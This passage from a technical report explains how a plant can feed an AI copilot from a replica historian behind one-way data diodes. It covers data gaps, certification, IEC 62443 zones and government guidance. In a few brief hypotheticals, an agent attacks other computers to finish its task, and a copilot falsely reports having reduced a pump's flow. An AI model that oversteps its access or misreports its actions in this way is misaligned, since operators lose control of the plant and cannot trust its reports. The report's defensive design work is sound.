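| pydiode, no speed limit | Every packet sent twice | 100% |

Some programs needed far more extra data than one would expect from the average loss, probably because a burst can remove many packets from one group. Fixing the receiver helped at least as much as adding extra data. In a simple test program at 500 Mbit/s, only 33% of transfers succeeded when one thread (a strand of work inside the program) both read packets and wrote them out. With a second thread for the writing, all 10,000 succeeded without error correction. Story and den Besten therefore advise developers to reduce losses first, then repair the rest. Slowing the sender down is less reliable, because some settings failed more often at lower speeds.

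A score of 100% in these tests is limited evidence that a link will be reliable all year, because our example plant would send as much data as 10,000 of these transfers in about three days. Commercial gateways may do better, but Story and den Besten note that vendors publish no reliability figures to compare.

A modest amount of extra data cannot make up for a long outage. If the outside proxy is down for a minute while it restarts, it misses 3 million measurements. The plant-side proxy can keep recent data and resend it on a schedule, or a staff member can start a resend after a call from outside.

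### Testing and certification

An engineer can test an installed link by sending traffic towards the plant and checking that none arrives. This test is useful, but a well-configured firewall would also block the traffic. To show that the barrier is physical, the engineer has to trace the fibre, inspect the parts at both ends and confirm with an optical power meter that no light travels towards the plant.

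Buyers rarely take a sealed product apart, so many rely on Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. A laboratory checks the product against its security target, a document that describes what the product should do and under which conditions. Evaluation assurance levels (EALs) run from 1 to 7 and indicate how thoroughly the laboratory examined those claims.

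One such evaluation, in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Certificate Report* (2022), covers two data diode models from ST Engineering, one with a single diode and one with two. Each diode has a sending board and a receiving board, joined only by a pair of modified optical modules. The sender's module has no light sensor, and the receiver's module has no transmitter. The boards also have independent power supplies, according to the *Data Diode Security Target*.

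The laboratory, An Security, evaluated the device at EAL4 and added a vulnerability search that assumes a highly capable attacker (AVA_VAN.5). It repeated all of the manufacturer's tests and added one to check that interrupting the power could not defeat the one-way rule. The testers also looked for unintended return paths. They measured the LED output at the receiver's network port for traces of data from the receiving network, and the internal power lines for signals hidden in small variations. They found no exploitable weakness in the tested configuration.

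The evaluation covered one security function, which is that data flows only from the sending network to the receiving network. It did not cover whether every packet arrives or whether a replica historian matches the original. The result also holds only if the device is in a physically secure place, its users are trustworthy and trained, and the two networks have no other connection.

The certificate applies only to version 2.2.1055 and runs until July 2027 unless the agency extends it. Countries in the Common Criteria arrangement accept one another's evaluations of this kind only up to EAL2, so international recognition is partial. Waterfall presents the certification of its own gateways as proof that they can withstand even the most sophisticated attacks imaginable, but the Singapore agency notes that certification does not guarantee absolute security.

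A certificate may also cover only part of a product. OPSWAT (2024) defines the evaluated part of its NetWall Optical Diode as a software component, with a sending and a receiving module, that works with optical diodes. The evaluation excludes the web interface and the configuration database, which run on the same appliances. An owner who asks only whether a product has a Common Criteria certificate could miss these exclusions.

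Some governments require a particular assurance level. GCSB's *Diodes* (2025), a chapter of New Zealand's government security manual, accepts EAL2 or an approved protection profile (a standard set of requirements) for a one-way gateway that protects a "restricted" network. It requires a high-assurance diode for networks classified "confidential" or above. These rules are meant for classified information, and a plant may face different threats. The chapter also recommends monitoring how much data crosses the link, because a sudden change can indicate an attack. Plant operators could use the same measurement to notice when an export has stopped.

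### The exact guarantee

As long as the hardware is intact and points outward, no data enters the plant through this link, even if an intruder takes over the outside proxy or an administrator makes a mistake there. A copilot that confuses an increase with a decrease cannot change the pump's setpoint through the link. The owner doesn't have to prove this again after every software update, as they would with permissions and firewall rules, but somebody should still check that the cables and parts haven't changed.

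The guarantee covers only the link. In Story and den Besten's laboratory, an ordinary Ethernet cable also connected the two test computers so that the sender could control the receiver and automate the trials. In a plant, the same cable would let an intruder bypass the one-way link, even though the link would still pass every test. Attackers entered the second Polish plant through a connection of this kind, a mobile network.

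The link also does not ensure that the data is accurate. If the pump's vibration sensor sticks at 3.1 millimetres per second, the gateway delivers 3.1 every time, and the copilot may report that a failing bearing is healthy. An intruder already inside the control network could cause the same error by forging the readings before they reach the gateway. Checksums would not reveal either problem, since they only confirm that the data arrived as the plant-side proxy sent it.

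## Copying plant data to a replica outside the control network

A copilot cannot send queries through a one-way link, so the plant has to send the data out in advance. The plant copies past measurements to a replica historian, which the copilot queries. CISA advises plants to push data out to AI systems so that these systems don't need lasting access to the control network. NCSC recommends copying the plant's historian one way into the DMZ and having business systems query the copy.

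### Copying the historian

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes how Waterfall's gateway copies a historian. A vibration reading from the cooling pump would take this route:

1. Software on the plant side of the gateway connects to the historian and queries it for data.
2. The historian returns the records.
3. The gateway sends the records over the one-way link.
4. Software on the outside connects to the replica historian as a client and asks it to insert the records with their original times.
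5. Engineers and the copilot query the replica.

Because of the protocol break, the query and its result stay inside the plant, and the insert request and its confirmation stay outside.

The replica also needs to include information that explains what the values mean. OPSWAT's *AVEVA PI Connector*, a manual for copying the PI historian made by the software company AVEVA, describes the information that crosses the link. The connector sends the list of tags and their attributes every 12 minutes to two hours, so a newly installed sensor may not appear in the replica immediately. It also sends digital state tables, which translate stored numbers into words. OPSWAT's *Why Modern Integrations Matter for AVEVA PI Environments* gives "running", "idle" and "fault" as examples. Without that table, a copilot might find that the pump went from state 1 to state 3 but have no record of what those states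 mean.

Some historian replication needs traffic in both directions. According to OPSWAT's *Aspentech IP.21 Historian Replication with MSMQ*, copying AspenTech's IP.21 historian requires OPSWAT's "bilateral" gateway and a bilateral TCP connection. An owner who wants a physical guarantee of one-way flow should therefore ask how the vendor's product copies the plant's historian.

### Live servers and alarm logs

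Some analytics software reads current values from an OPC UA server instead of querying a historian. In the design AWS describes, the plant side of the gateway acts as an OPC UA client and reads the variables from the plant's server. The outside of the gateway provides a replica server with the same variables, and another program reads the replica and uploads the values to Amazon's cloud. The gateway copies every variable by default, but an engineer can choose to copy only some.

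AWS also describes a version for MQTT, a protocol in which machines publish messages to a central server called a broker. The gateway acts as the broker inside the plant, and its outside half forwards the messages to the cloud.

An OPC UA client may also try to write to the replica. If the replica server accepts a new flow setpoint of 90, the next update from the plant will probably change it back to 100. In the meantime, the copilot could tell an engineer that it has reduced the flow, although the pump's PLC never received the request. The replica should refuse all writes so that the copilot gets an error message.

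Alarm and event logs are easier to send in that many devices produce them as syslog, a simple message format that can travel over UDP without a reply. The plant-side software collects the messages and sends them across, and the outside software adds them to a log server. Owl Cyber Defense's *Natural Gas Company Enables Secures Transfer of Production Data to HQ*, a vendor's account, describes a gas company that sends both syslog messages and PI historian data through data diodes to its headquarters, where staff can monitor the plant's alarms.

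A lost alarm message does more harm than a lost measurement. The next vibration reading replaces a missing one a second later, but the message that a low-flow alarm has started may come only once. If the message that the alarm has ended goes missing, the replica could show the alarm as active for weeks. The plant side can prevent this by regularly sending a complete list of active alarms. Staff at headquarters cannot acknowledge an alarm through the link, so they have to phone the control room.

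### Where to put the replica

A plant can place the replica in a DMZ between two firewalls, on the business network behind a one-way link, or in a DMZ that receives its data over a one-way link. To compare these designs, suppose an intruder has taken over the copilot and sends two writes. The first would change yesterday's vibration reading in the replica historian from 3.1 to 1.0. The second is the Modbus request that lowers the pump's flow setpoint from 100 to 90.

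With two firewalls, the outer one lets the copilot's server reach only the replica. The historian write reaches the replica, which rejects it if the copilot's account is read-only. The outer firewall blocks the Modbus request. To get further, the intruder has to take over the replica's server and attack the inner firewall from there. NIST warns that attackers could use the services in a DMZ to move into the control network, and calls for plants to monitor and protect those services.

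If the replica fetches its data from the plant's historian, the inner firewall needs a rule that lets the replica open connections to the historian, and an intruder on the replica can use the same rule. If the historian opens the connection instead, the firewall doesn't need that rule, but replies still enter the plant. Either way, the intruder may reach the controllers through the historian.

With a one-way link and no DMZ, the Modbus request has no path to the PLC, even if the intruder controls the replica and the outside half of the gateway. But the replica is more exposed, because any office computer on the same network can try to log in to it or exploit a flaw in its software.

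NCSC recommends combining a one-way link, which protects the control network, with an outer firewall, which limits who can reach the replica. Business systems query the replica through an HTTP-based interface that requires strong authentication and can reject any request that isn't a read.

| Placement | Write to the replica | Write to the pump's PLC | What an intruder needs to reach the PLC by this route |
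|---|---|---|---|
| DMZ between two firewalls | Fails if the account is read-only | The outer firewall blocks it | Control of the replica and a way through the inner firewall |
| One-way link, replica on the business network | Fails if the account is read-only, but more machines can attack the replica | No path | A physical change to the link |
| One-way link into a DMZ | Fails if the account is read-only, and few machines can reach the replica | No path | A physical change to the link |

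The one-way designs also help during an attack, when a plant may need to disconnect itself from the business network. Disconnecting would stop updates to a replica between two firewalls, but NCSC notes that a plant with data diodes may be able to keep sending measurements and logs while it cuts its other connections. NCSC suggests extra monitoring during that time to check that incoming values stay within their expected ranges.

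### Why a write changes only the copy

If the replica's permissions fail and the intruder changes yesterday's vibration reading to 1.0, the plant's historian still holds 3.1, and the pump runs as before because its PLC uses neither database. The replication software has no step that sends changes from the replica back to the plant, and the one-way link would block them if it did.

Ordinary replication software can follow the same one-way rule without special hardware. AVEVA's *How replication is handled for different types of data* explains that the system copies changes to old values from the first historian to the second, but not from the second to the first. But the two historians may still communicate over an ordinary network, which, unlike a one-way link, would let an intruder bypass the replication software and attack the first historian directly.

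The false reading could stay in the replica and mislead people who rely on it until someone notices the error. Staff can check a suspicious value against the plant's historian, which the intruder could not change through the link.

### One question from start to finish

To answer a hypothetical question such as "Why has vibration on this pump risen?", a copilot would use typical plant data. In a similar fictional case from CISA, an AI system that predicts generator failures needs data including sensor readings and maintenance records.

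A maintenance engineer types the question at an office computer. The copilot's software looks up the pump in an equipment list to find its tags. The language model then writes a query for 30 days of data, and the software sends it to the replica historian under the copilot's own account. CISA recommends logging an AI system under an identity distinct from ordinary user and machine names, so staff can see which queries came from the copilot.

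The replica returns these values:

| Measurement | 30 days ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing vibration | 3.1 mm/s | 4.6 mm/s |
| Flow | 100 m³/h | 100 m³/h |
| Motor speed | 1,450 rpm | 1,510 rpm |
| Pressure at the pump inlet | 0.8 bar | 0.5 bar |

These numbers have several possible explanations. The bearing may be wearing out, or an operator may have increased the speed. The copilot looks at other records to narrow them down. Under the control logic, the PLC speeds up the motor whenever flow falls below the setpoint, so a steady flow at a higher speed suggests that something is restricting the water. A drawing shows a strainer, which filters out debris, just before the pump. According to the maintenance records, fitters replaced the bearing four months ago but last cleaned the strainer 14 months ago.

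The copilot answers that a partly blocked strainer is the most likely cause. Low inlet pressure can make vapour bubbles form and collapse inside the pump, which shakes it. The copilot suggests inspecting the strainer first and lists the records it used. The engineer can then order the inspection. If the engineer also wants to reduce the flow, they phone the control room, and an operator decides whether to change the setpoint.

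Only part of this data comes from the historian:

| Data | Where it might be | How it reaches the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance records | Business network | Direct query |
| Drawings | Document store on the business network, or an engineering computer in the plant | Direct query, or a file sent over the one-way link |
| Control logic | Engineering computer in the control network | An exported file sent over the one-way link |
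| Alarms | Alarm server in the control network | Log replication |
| Detailed vibration recordings | Condition monitoring system | A separate database copy or file transfer |

Someone has to export a new control logic file whenever engineers change the logic, or the copilot will explain the pump's behaviour using old rules. A date and version number on the file would at least let the copilot show which logic it used.

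Drawings and logic are also sensitive. CISA says such engineering data has lasting value to attackers, while individual process measurements are ephemeral. It warns that even measurements can remain in a model for a long time if a vendor trains on them. A one-way link does not keep data secret once it has left the plant. To limit the risk, an owner can export only the logic for equipment the copilot covers, run the model on the company's own servers, or forbid the vendor to train on the data.

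### What the replica leaves out

The copilot can use only tags that somebody chose to export. With OPSWAT's connector, an engineer selects groups of tags and can block particular attributes from crossing. If the inlet pressure had been outside the selected groups, the copilot in the example would have missed one of the main signs of a blocked strainer. Someone at the plant would have had to add the tag to the export before the copilot could read it.

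The plant system and the replica also need matching tag definitions. VTScada, a supervisory control program, requires each exported tag to have a counterpart with an identical ID in the outside application, according to its *Data Diode Support* manual. Without that counterpart, the data arrives but has no readable name, and users cannot plot it.

Historians also discard detail to save space. Many use a deadband, a band around the last reported value within which the software ignores changes. GE's *Notes on Collector and Archive Compression* gives the example of a measurement with a range of 0 to 500 and a deadband of 20%, or 100 units. The value has to move by more than 50 units, half the deadband, before the software reports a new one.

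Applied to a vibration sensor with a range of 0 to 25 mm/s, the same setting gives:

25 × 20% ÷ 2 = 2.5 mm/s

The rise from 3.1 to 4.6 mm/s in the copilot example is only 1.5 mm/s, so the historian would not have recorded it. A 1% deadband would lower the threshold to 0.125 mm/s and make the rise clearly visible. Engineers may have chosen a wide deadband years ago, when nobody expected to analyse the measurement closely.

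AVEVA's PI software applies a similar test before data reaches the archive. When a value falls outside the deadband, the software sends both that value and the one just before it, so a chart can show a sudden jump instead of a slow rise from the last reported value.

A second filter can remove more points. *Exception Compression and their Impacts On PI System Performance* (Bregenzer, 2023) describes the "swinging door" method, which drops values that the historian can recreate closely enough by drawing a straight line between the ones it keeps. If vibration rises steadily from 3.1 to 3.5 over five readings, the historian may need only the first and last. This works well for slow trends, but it loses brief fluctuations smaller than the permitted deviation.

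Copying can add a second filter. AVEVA's *ExcMax ExcMin and ExcDev (exception processing)* describes the settings for this filter in an interface that copies data from one PI historian to another. If the first historian ignores changes of up to 0.1 mm/s and the copying software does the same, the latest value in the replica can differ from the sensor's reading by up to 0.2 mm/s. An engineer who wants a faithful copy should switch off the copying software's filter.

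Even the original historian rarely holds a full vibration signal. Analysts diagnose many bearing faults from recordings with thousands of samples per second, but the historian might store one overall vibration level each second. A copilot with only that level can detect an increase in vibration but may be unable to tell a damaged bearing from a blocked strainer.

### Outages, gap checks and resending

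Two historians on an ordinary network can recover from an outage automatically. In AVEVA's *Streaming Replication*, when the second historian becomes unavailable, the first saves the outgoing data locally and sends it once the connection returns. This works because the first historian can detect that the second has stopped responding.

A one-way link can't signal to the plant's historian that the outside server has failed, so VTScada's plant-side program keeps transmitting. The plant's historian still has the records, but the replica lacks everything sent during the outage.

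The receiving program outside the control network therefore has to detect missing records. VTScada's plant-side program regularly sends a summary, which the outside program compares with what it has received. For example, a summary might show 300 records from the pump's vibration tag between 14:00 and 14:05. If the replica has only 240, 60 are missing. When the check fails, VTScada displays an error with the time of the last transmission that matched.

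The repair then takes a phone call and a few steps inside the plant:

1. Someone outside fixes the server and notes the time of the last good transmission.
2. They pass this time to an operator in the plant.
3. The operator tells the sending program to start again from that time.
4. The program resends the missing data and then returns to live values.
5. The outside program runs its check again and reports whether the two sides match.

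In VTScada, the chosen time refers to when the program sent the data, which may be later than when the historian recorded it. Suppose transmission stopped on 10 September and resumed on 20 September, when the program sent the ten days of accumulated records. An operator who later restarts from 20 September will resend those records as well.

OPSWAT's connector can fill gaps by going back between half an hour and 168 hours, which is one week. An engineer can also request a particular period for selected tags. The connector limits the speed of this backfill to between 1,000 and 20,000 values a second, and the chosen limit makes a large difference after a long outage. If a historian stores 1,000 values a second, a week contains 604.8 million values. At the fastest setting, the repair takes:

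604.8 million ÷ 20,000 = 30,240 seconds, or 8.4 hours

At the slowest setting, it takes another week. Scheduled resends avoid the phone call, but sending each day's data again every night roughly doubles the traffic.

Resending missing data works only while the plant still has it. VTScada's plant-side historian can delete records after a set period, so a gap that nobody notices before then becomes permanent. A repaired period may also contain more data points than the periods around it. AVEVA's PI software, for example, does not compress values that arrive out of order.

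Two-way replication can leave gaps as well. Rockwell Automation's *FactoryTalk Historian To Historian Interface User Guide* describes an interface that copies records forward in time without checking them and does not guarantee that the two archives will match exactly. A plant should therefore periodically compare samples from both historians, whichever kind of link it uses.

A chart can hide gaps in the replica's data. If the replica has no vibration data for Tuesday, its software may draw a straight line from Monday's last value to Wednesday's first. The copilot could then report that vibration was steady on Tuesday when it actually rose sharply and fell again. The copilot's software should check the replica's synchronization status before each answer and tell the user about any missing period.

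### How old the data is

Even without an outage, the replica is slightly behind the plant. Suppose the historian scans the pump's vibration once a second, the gateway collects records for five seconds before sending them, and transfer and insertion take two seconds. In the worst case, the vibration changes just after a scan, and the next scan just misses a batch:

1 s until the next scan + 5 s until the next batch + 2 s for transfer and insertion = 8 s

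The copilot can therefore base its answer on data up to eight seconds old. The average age is about five seconds, because a change waits on average half a second for the scan and 2.5 seconds for the batch. If the language model takes another 20 seconds to write its answer, the data may be 28 seconds old when the engineer reads it.

Some systems send files less often. *Distributed/mirrored Historians and Data Diodes*, a note from the historian installer AutomaTech, describes software that exports a file about every five minutes and sends it through a data diode. With the same scan and transfer times, the maximum age would be 303 seconds.

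Either delay is acceptable for a question about a strainer that has been clogging for a month. During a sudden shutdown, eight seconds could matter and five minutes certainly would, so operators should rely on their control room screens. The copilot should show the time of its newest reading with each answer, but with a deadband, an old timestamp can mean either that the value has barely changed or that the data has stopped arriving. PI's exception settings help to distinguish the two by including a maximum time between reports, after which the software sends the value even if it hasn't changed.

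### Use in practice

Companies have used one-way links for cloud analytics for several years. Owl Cyber Defense's *A New Paradigm* says that GE and Microsoft pioneered cloud-based monitoring and analytics of plant equipment, with Owl's data diodes protecting the plants. Owl, which sells the diodes, gives no figures for data volume, delay or results. Its account supports the claim that analytics can work with data from a one-way link, but doesn't show how well a language-model copilot would perform.

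More recent vendor material mentions AI directly. Waterfall offers its gateways for AI projects and claims installations at thousands of sites, but does not say how many supply data to AI systems. OPC Foundation's *Feeding OPC UA data to AI models*, a sponsored article from September 2025, promotes a product by Integration Objects that passes OPC UA data through a DMZ to AI models. The article names no customer. It describes the product as a software platform with encryption and access controls, so a buyer who wants a physical barrier would have to add a one-way link.

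GE Vernova's shutdown assistant is better evidence for copilots, because a plant could send all the data behind the assistant's diagnosis to a replica. An owner could test the idea cheaply by giving a copilot an exported copy of past data and asking about faults that engineers have already explained.

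## Zones and conduits under IEC 62443

The link into the DMZ crosses only one of a plant's boundaries. Others separate the pump's PLC from the historian and from the safety system that can stop the pump. A plant can't put one-way hardware at all of them, because many historians have to send requests to the controllers they read. To decide how strong each boundary should be, many engineers use IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develops it with the International Society of Automation (ISA). Part 3-2 describes how to divide a plant and choose a level of protection for each piece. Part 3-3 lists what a control system must be able to do at each level.

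### How to divide a plant

A zone is a group of assets that share security requirements. A conduit is a group of communication channels between zones that share security requirements. For the cooling pump, the work under part 3-2 would go like this:

1. Define the system. The owner lists the equipment, draws a perimeter around it and marks every access point, including a vendor's modem.
2. Assess the initial risk. The assessors work out the worst that could happen if someone interfered with the system. For a hazardous process, they start from the plant's existing hazard analysis. Here the worst case is a loss of cooling that damages whatever the pump cools.
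3. Partition the system into zones and conduits, based on how critical the equipment is, what it does, where it stands, who is responsible for it and who needs access.
4. Assess each zone and conduit in detail if the initial risk is higher than the owner can tolerate. The assessors list threats and weaknesses, then estimate how likely and how harmful each threat is.
5. Set a target IEC security level for each zone and conduit, as part of the detailed assessment.
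6. Document the results in a requirements specification. It includes drawings that assign every asset to a zone or conduit, the assumptions about the site, and the risk the owner will tolerate.
7. Obtain the approval of the owner's management. The people who carry out the assessment usually lack the authority to accept a risk on the company's behalf.

ENISA's *Zoning and Conduits for Railways* (2022), from the EU's cyber security agency, applies the same method to railways.

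Part 3-2 limits the owner's choices in the third step. Business equipment and control equipment must be in separate zones. Safety equipment should have its own zone, and if the owner can't separate it, the whole zone that contains it counts as safety-related. Wireless devices, devices that connect over outside networks, and temporary equipment such as maintenance laptops and USB sticks should also have their own zones. A cloud copilot that logged in to the plant should therefore have its own zone too.

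Many engineers start from the Purdue levels when they define zones. Trout Software, a security vendor, calls these levels only a first draft, because zones should follow risk. An operator station and an engineering computer may share a network and look much alike, but there is a reason to separate them, since someone who takes over the engineering computer can rewrite the PLC's program.

### A risk calculation for the pump

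Part 3-2 lets the owner choose the scale for measuring risk. Suppose the assessors rate consequence and likelihood from 1 to 5 each and multiply the two, and the owner tolerates a risk of up to 5. One threat they assess is an intruder who takes over the copilot's server and lowers the pump's flow setpoint.

| Barrier between the business network and the control network | Consequence | Likelihood | Risk |
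|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Firewall | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| One-way link | 4 | 1 | 4 |

This owner needs the one-way link. An owner who tolerates a risk of 8 could stop at the firewall and still follow the standard. The result also depends on the assessors' judgement. After the attacks in Poland, some might rate the likelihood with a firewall at 3 instead of 2, which would raise the risk to 12.

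The rating of 1 for the one-way link covers only this route. An intruder who reaches the PLC through a vendor's laptop is a separate threat with its own row.

### The attacker at each level

The four IEC security levels differ in the attacker that a zone or conduit has to withstand:

| IEC security level | Assumed attacker | Example at the pump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody hostile, only carelessness or accident | An engineer changes the setpoint of the wrong pump |
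| 2 | Someone who acts on purpose, with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation | An intruder tries default passwords on a login page |
| 3 | Someone with sophisticated means, moderate resources, knowledge of control systems and moderate motivation | A group loads altered logic into the PLC |
| 4 | Someone with sophisticated means, extensive resources, knowledge of control systems and high motivation | A state-backed team spends months preparing an attack on this plant |

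Real attackers don't always fit the scale. Those in Poland used default passwords, a simple means, but also knew how to disable several makes of controller.

AI systems are also hard to place on the IEC 62443 scale of security levels. If a copilot drops a minus sign, the error is accidental, so security level 1 covers it. If an intruder controls the copilot, the level depends on the intruder's skills and resources. An agent that attacks other computers because this helps it finish a task has no obvious place on a scale based on human motives. A cautious owner could rate such an agent by its skill and ignore motivation.

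The number of requirements grows quickly with the security level. *IEC 62443*, a guide by the consultancy SEQRED, counts 37 requirements at IEC security level 1 and another 23 at level 2.

A target can be a single number or a set of seven, one for each group of requirements in part 3-3: identification and authentication, control over what users may do, system integrity, data confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and availability of resources. The zone with the pump's PLC might have a target of 3 for restricted data flow and only 1 for confidentiality, because a stranger who learns the flow rate can do little harm with it. A one-way link contributes mainly to restricted data flow and does not affect who can log in at the operator station.

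### Rules for restricted data flow

Two requirements in the restricted-data-flow group cover the boundaries between networks. Each has a basic form and stricter additions that apply at higher IEC security levels.

| Requirement | What the control system must be able to do | Applies from IEC security level |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, basic form | Separate control traffic from other traffic logically, for example with virtual networks on shared switches | 1 |
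| Physical segmentation | Run control networks on separate equipment, and critical control networks apart from other control networks | 2 |
| Independence | Provide its own network services, such as address assignment, without a connection to the business network | 3 |
| Isolation of critical networks | Isolate critical control networks from the others both logically and physically | 4 |
| Boundary protection, basic form | Monitor and control traffic between zones | 1 |
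| Deny by default | Block all traffic except what someone has specifically permitted | 2 |
| Island mode | Cut itself off from all outside communication | 3 |
| Fail close | Stop all traffic across the boundary when the protection there fails | 3 |

Under the fail-close rule, blocking the traffic must not interfere with the safety instrumented system, so a plant shouldn't route a signal that stops the pump through a firewall that may block it.

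The group has two further requirements. The first, which applies at all four IEC security levels, is that a system can partition data and applications by how critical they are. The second restricts email and similar messages between people. At levels 1 and 2, the control system must be able to block such messages from outside, though it may still send alarms out by email. At levels 3 and 4, it must be able to block them in both directions.

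Two networks with separate switches and cables are physically segmented even if a firewall between them passes traffic both ways, so physical segmentation does not require one-way hardware. HMS Networks' *Zones and Conduits* (2024), a vendor's article, confirms that physical segmentation becomes necessary at IEC security level 2, but also presents industrial firewalls as suitable conduits.

### Whether the standard requires one-way hardware

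Part 3-3 allows one-way hardware but does not require it, even at IEC security level 4. It lists unidirectional gateways among the devices that can protect a boundary, along with proxies, routers, firewalls and encrypted tunnels. It also mentions outbound-only traffic as one way to protect a control network from a flood of messages. Even diode vendors do not claim that the standard requires their hardware. OPSWAT's *Into the Breach*, for example, calls a data diode "an excellent option" for meeting the standard.

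A one-way link satisfies much of the boundary requirement. It blocks all inbound traffic by default, and it fails closed because it carries nothing without power. It also makes island mode easier, since nothing inside the plant depends on a reply from outside. But the plant still has to monitor the boundary and decide which data may leave, which takes software and people on the plant side.

Several parts of the series have changed since 2024. None of the changes seems to add a requirement for one-way hardware:

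- ISA revised part 2-1, on running a security programme, in 2024. Its requirements leave owners free to choose the approach that suits them.
- IEC (2025) published part 2-2 in March 2025. It explains how to use the existing parts to develop protective measures for a plant in operation.
- IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025), which is part 1-6, came out in December 2025. It offers guidance on internet-connected industrial devices and cloud services.
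- DIN, the German standards body, lists a project from July 2026 to align part 4-2, on components, with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

Parts 3-2 and 3-3, which matter most here, may still change. ISAGCA's *Status of the 62443 Standards*, by a co-chair of the ISA committee, reports that second editions of both are in preparation. Singapore Standards' *Draft SS IEC 62443-3-2:2026* (2026) still adopts the 2020 text of part 3-2 unchanged, so an owner designing a plant now will probably work from the existing edition.

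### The example plant in seven zones

Suppose the owner of the cooling pump wants a copilot that runs on a business server and sends its questions to a language model in a vendor's cloud. The zones might look like this:

| Zone | What it contains | Target IEC security level |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The sensors, logic and switch that stop the pump in an emergency | 3 |
| Basic control | The PLC, motor drive, operator stations and engineering computer | 3 |
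| Site servers | The plant's historian, the alarm server and the plant side of the gateway | 2 |
| DMZ | The outside of the gateway, the replica historian and a file server | 2 |
| Business | The copilot's server, office computers and maintenance records | None; office security rules apply |
| Cloud | The vendor's language model | None; the contract with the vendor applies |
| Maintenance laptop | A laptop that engineers connect for updates and repairs | 3 |

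For brevity, this example puts the engineering computer in the same zone as the operator stations. The cloud has its own zone because the owner controls neither its equipment nor its staff. Part 1-6 of the standard covers cloud services for industrial devices, though it was not written with copilots in mind. It includes a section on the importance of contracts with the suppliers of those services.

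These zones have seven conduits between them:

| Conduit | Direction | Content | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety to basic control | One way | Emergency stops and safety measurements | One-way link |
| Basic control and site servers | Both ways | Read requests in; measurements, alarms and exported logic files out | Firewall with a filter that lets in only read requests |
| Site servers to DMZ | One way | Historian records, alarm logs and logic files | One-way link |
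| DMZ and business | Both ways | The copilot's queries in, results out | Firewall and a read-only account |
| Business and cloud | Both ways | Questions and selected data out, answers back | Firewall that permits only the vendor's address, and encryption |
| Maintenance laptop and basic control | Both ways | Software updates and new logic in, backups out | A malware scan, and an engineer who connects the cable only for planned work |
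| Maintenance laptop and safety | Both ways | New safety logic in, backups out | The same, plus a key switch on the safety controller that blocks changes |

Niedermaier also places one-way links between the safety zone and the control zone, and between the control zone and the DMZ. With a one-way link out of the safety zone, an operator can't reset the safety system from the ordinary screen, so the plant needs a reset button with its own wire to the safety controller.

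An intruder who takes over the copilot has no conduit from the DMZ into the control network. However, an intruder who already controls the plant's historian only has to get past a firewall and a filter to reach the PLC.

Only two of the seven conduits use one-way hardware. The other five depend on software, contracts and the habits of engineers, and two of these five carry new logic to the controllers.

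Some plants, such as the two power plants with GE Vernova's assistant, don't let data leave the site. If a copilot at such a plant shares a zone with the historian, the one-way link does not separate the copilot from the PLC. The owner could put the copilot in its own zone within the plant and feed it through a second one-way link. The data would stay on site, and the copilot would still have no path to the pump.

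### A copilot that changes control logic

Some engineers want a copilot to write control logic as well as explain it. Suppose it finds that the pump's strainer is partly blocked and proposes a new PLC rule that caps the motor at 1,450 rpm if inlet pressure falls below 0.6 bar. The cap would limit the damage from vapour bubbles until someone cleans the strainer.

To load the rule, the copilot would need a conduit that carries programs from the business zone to the engineering computer in the basic control zone, and the plant has none. The new logic would have to pass through the DMZ and then the site servers to reach the engineering computer. Both firewalls would block it unless an administrator had specifically permitted it. The link between the site servers and the DMZ carries data only toward the DMZ, and no administrator can reverse it with a setting.

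The design gives the copilot no access to this conduit because an intruder who controlled the copilot could use the conduit to remove the rules that protect the pump. The copilot could also remove them by mistake if it was wrong about the pump.

An owner who still wants the conduit can add it, but must assess its risk and ask management to approve it. The conduit could be a second one-way link that points into the plant. NCSC calls this an anti-pattern (a common design that causes trouble) when software on the plant side has to process untrusted data and coordinate the two directions. Together the links form an ordinary two-way connection, and a flaw in that software could let an attacker in. For two-way traffic, NCSC describes a "cross domain solution", a set of controls built for one data flow. If untrusted data has to enter, NCSC expects, at least, that hardware will check the data's structure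 before any software reads it.

The engineer can also transfer the copilot's proposed rule by hand. The copilot displays the rule, and the engineer checks it, enters it on the engineering computer, tests it on a simulator and loads it during a planned stop. This takes hours instead of seconds, but it might catch a mistake such as a limit so low that the pump can no longer deliver enough water. The protection depends on how well the engineer checks the rule. If the engineer copies 200 lines without understanding them, the copilot can change the logic through the engineer, and no one-way link can block that.

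### Government advice on AI and connectivity

In joint guidance issued on 3 December 2025 with agencies from five other countries, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to prefer "push-based" designs, like the replica historian, or "brokered" ones, in which an intermediary stands between the plant and the AI system. Neither design should give the AI system persistent inbound access, because that would leave a permanent route for attackers.

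The agencies recommend one-way transfer patterns and audited staging buffers for data that goes to the business network. A staging buffer holds data in transit between two networks, and auditing it means recording what goes in and out. In the example plant, the replica historian and the file server in the DMZ could serve as audited buffers if the plant logs every transfer and query.

The agencies state that the guidance is voluntary and imposes no requirements, so it does not mandate data diodes. An owner could read "one-way transfer pattern" as a data diode or as a firewall rule that lets only the plant open connections. These give very different protection, because replies can come back through the firewall rule. The word "persistent" also leaves a gap, because a vendor's AI tool given access for a two-hour repair session does not have persistent access but could do a lot of damage in that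 time.

The agencies don't rule out AI systems that act on the process. If an AI system updates control logic, they advise building in points where a person must intervene, triggered for example by a safety threshold or a reading from a different sensor. They also want a way to fall back to ordinary automation or manual operation. But they write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

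The guidance also notes that international technical standards for AI mostly address office systems. For now, an owner connecting a copilot to a plant has to combine general AI advice with a standard like IEC 62443, much of which predates copilots.

The principles that NCSC (2026) and its partners published on 15 January 2026 apply to all connections, whether or not they involve AI. NCSC presents them as goals rather than minimum requirements. They include a rule that monitoring, analytics and business systems should observe plant equipment but have no direct control over it, and this rule fits copilots well.

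NCSC recommends one-way outbound traffic wherever possible. It considers the simplest form to be a one-way protocol such as UDP with suitable network rules. For sites that face serious threats or high risks, it suggests considering hardware such as data diodes. If a regulator's approved design falls short of an owner's own standards, NCSC advises adding controls of this kind.

Before any of this, NCSC wants a written business case for each connection. For the copilot, it would cover why the plant needs the connection, what benefit it brings, how much risk is acceptable, what could happen if an attacker took over the connection, and whether the plant would come to depend on it. It would also name a senior person responsible for the risk. An owner who follows part 3-2 will already have most of these answers.

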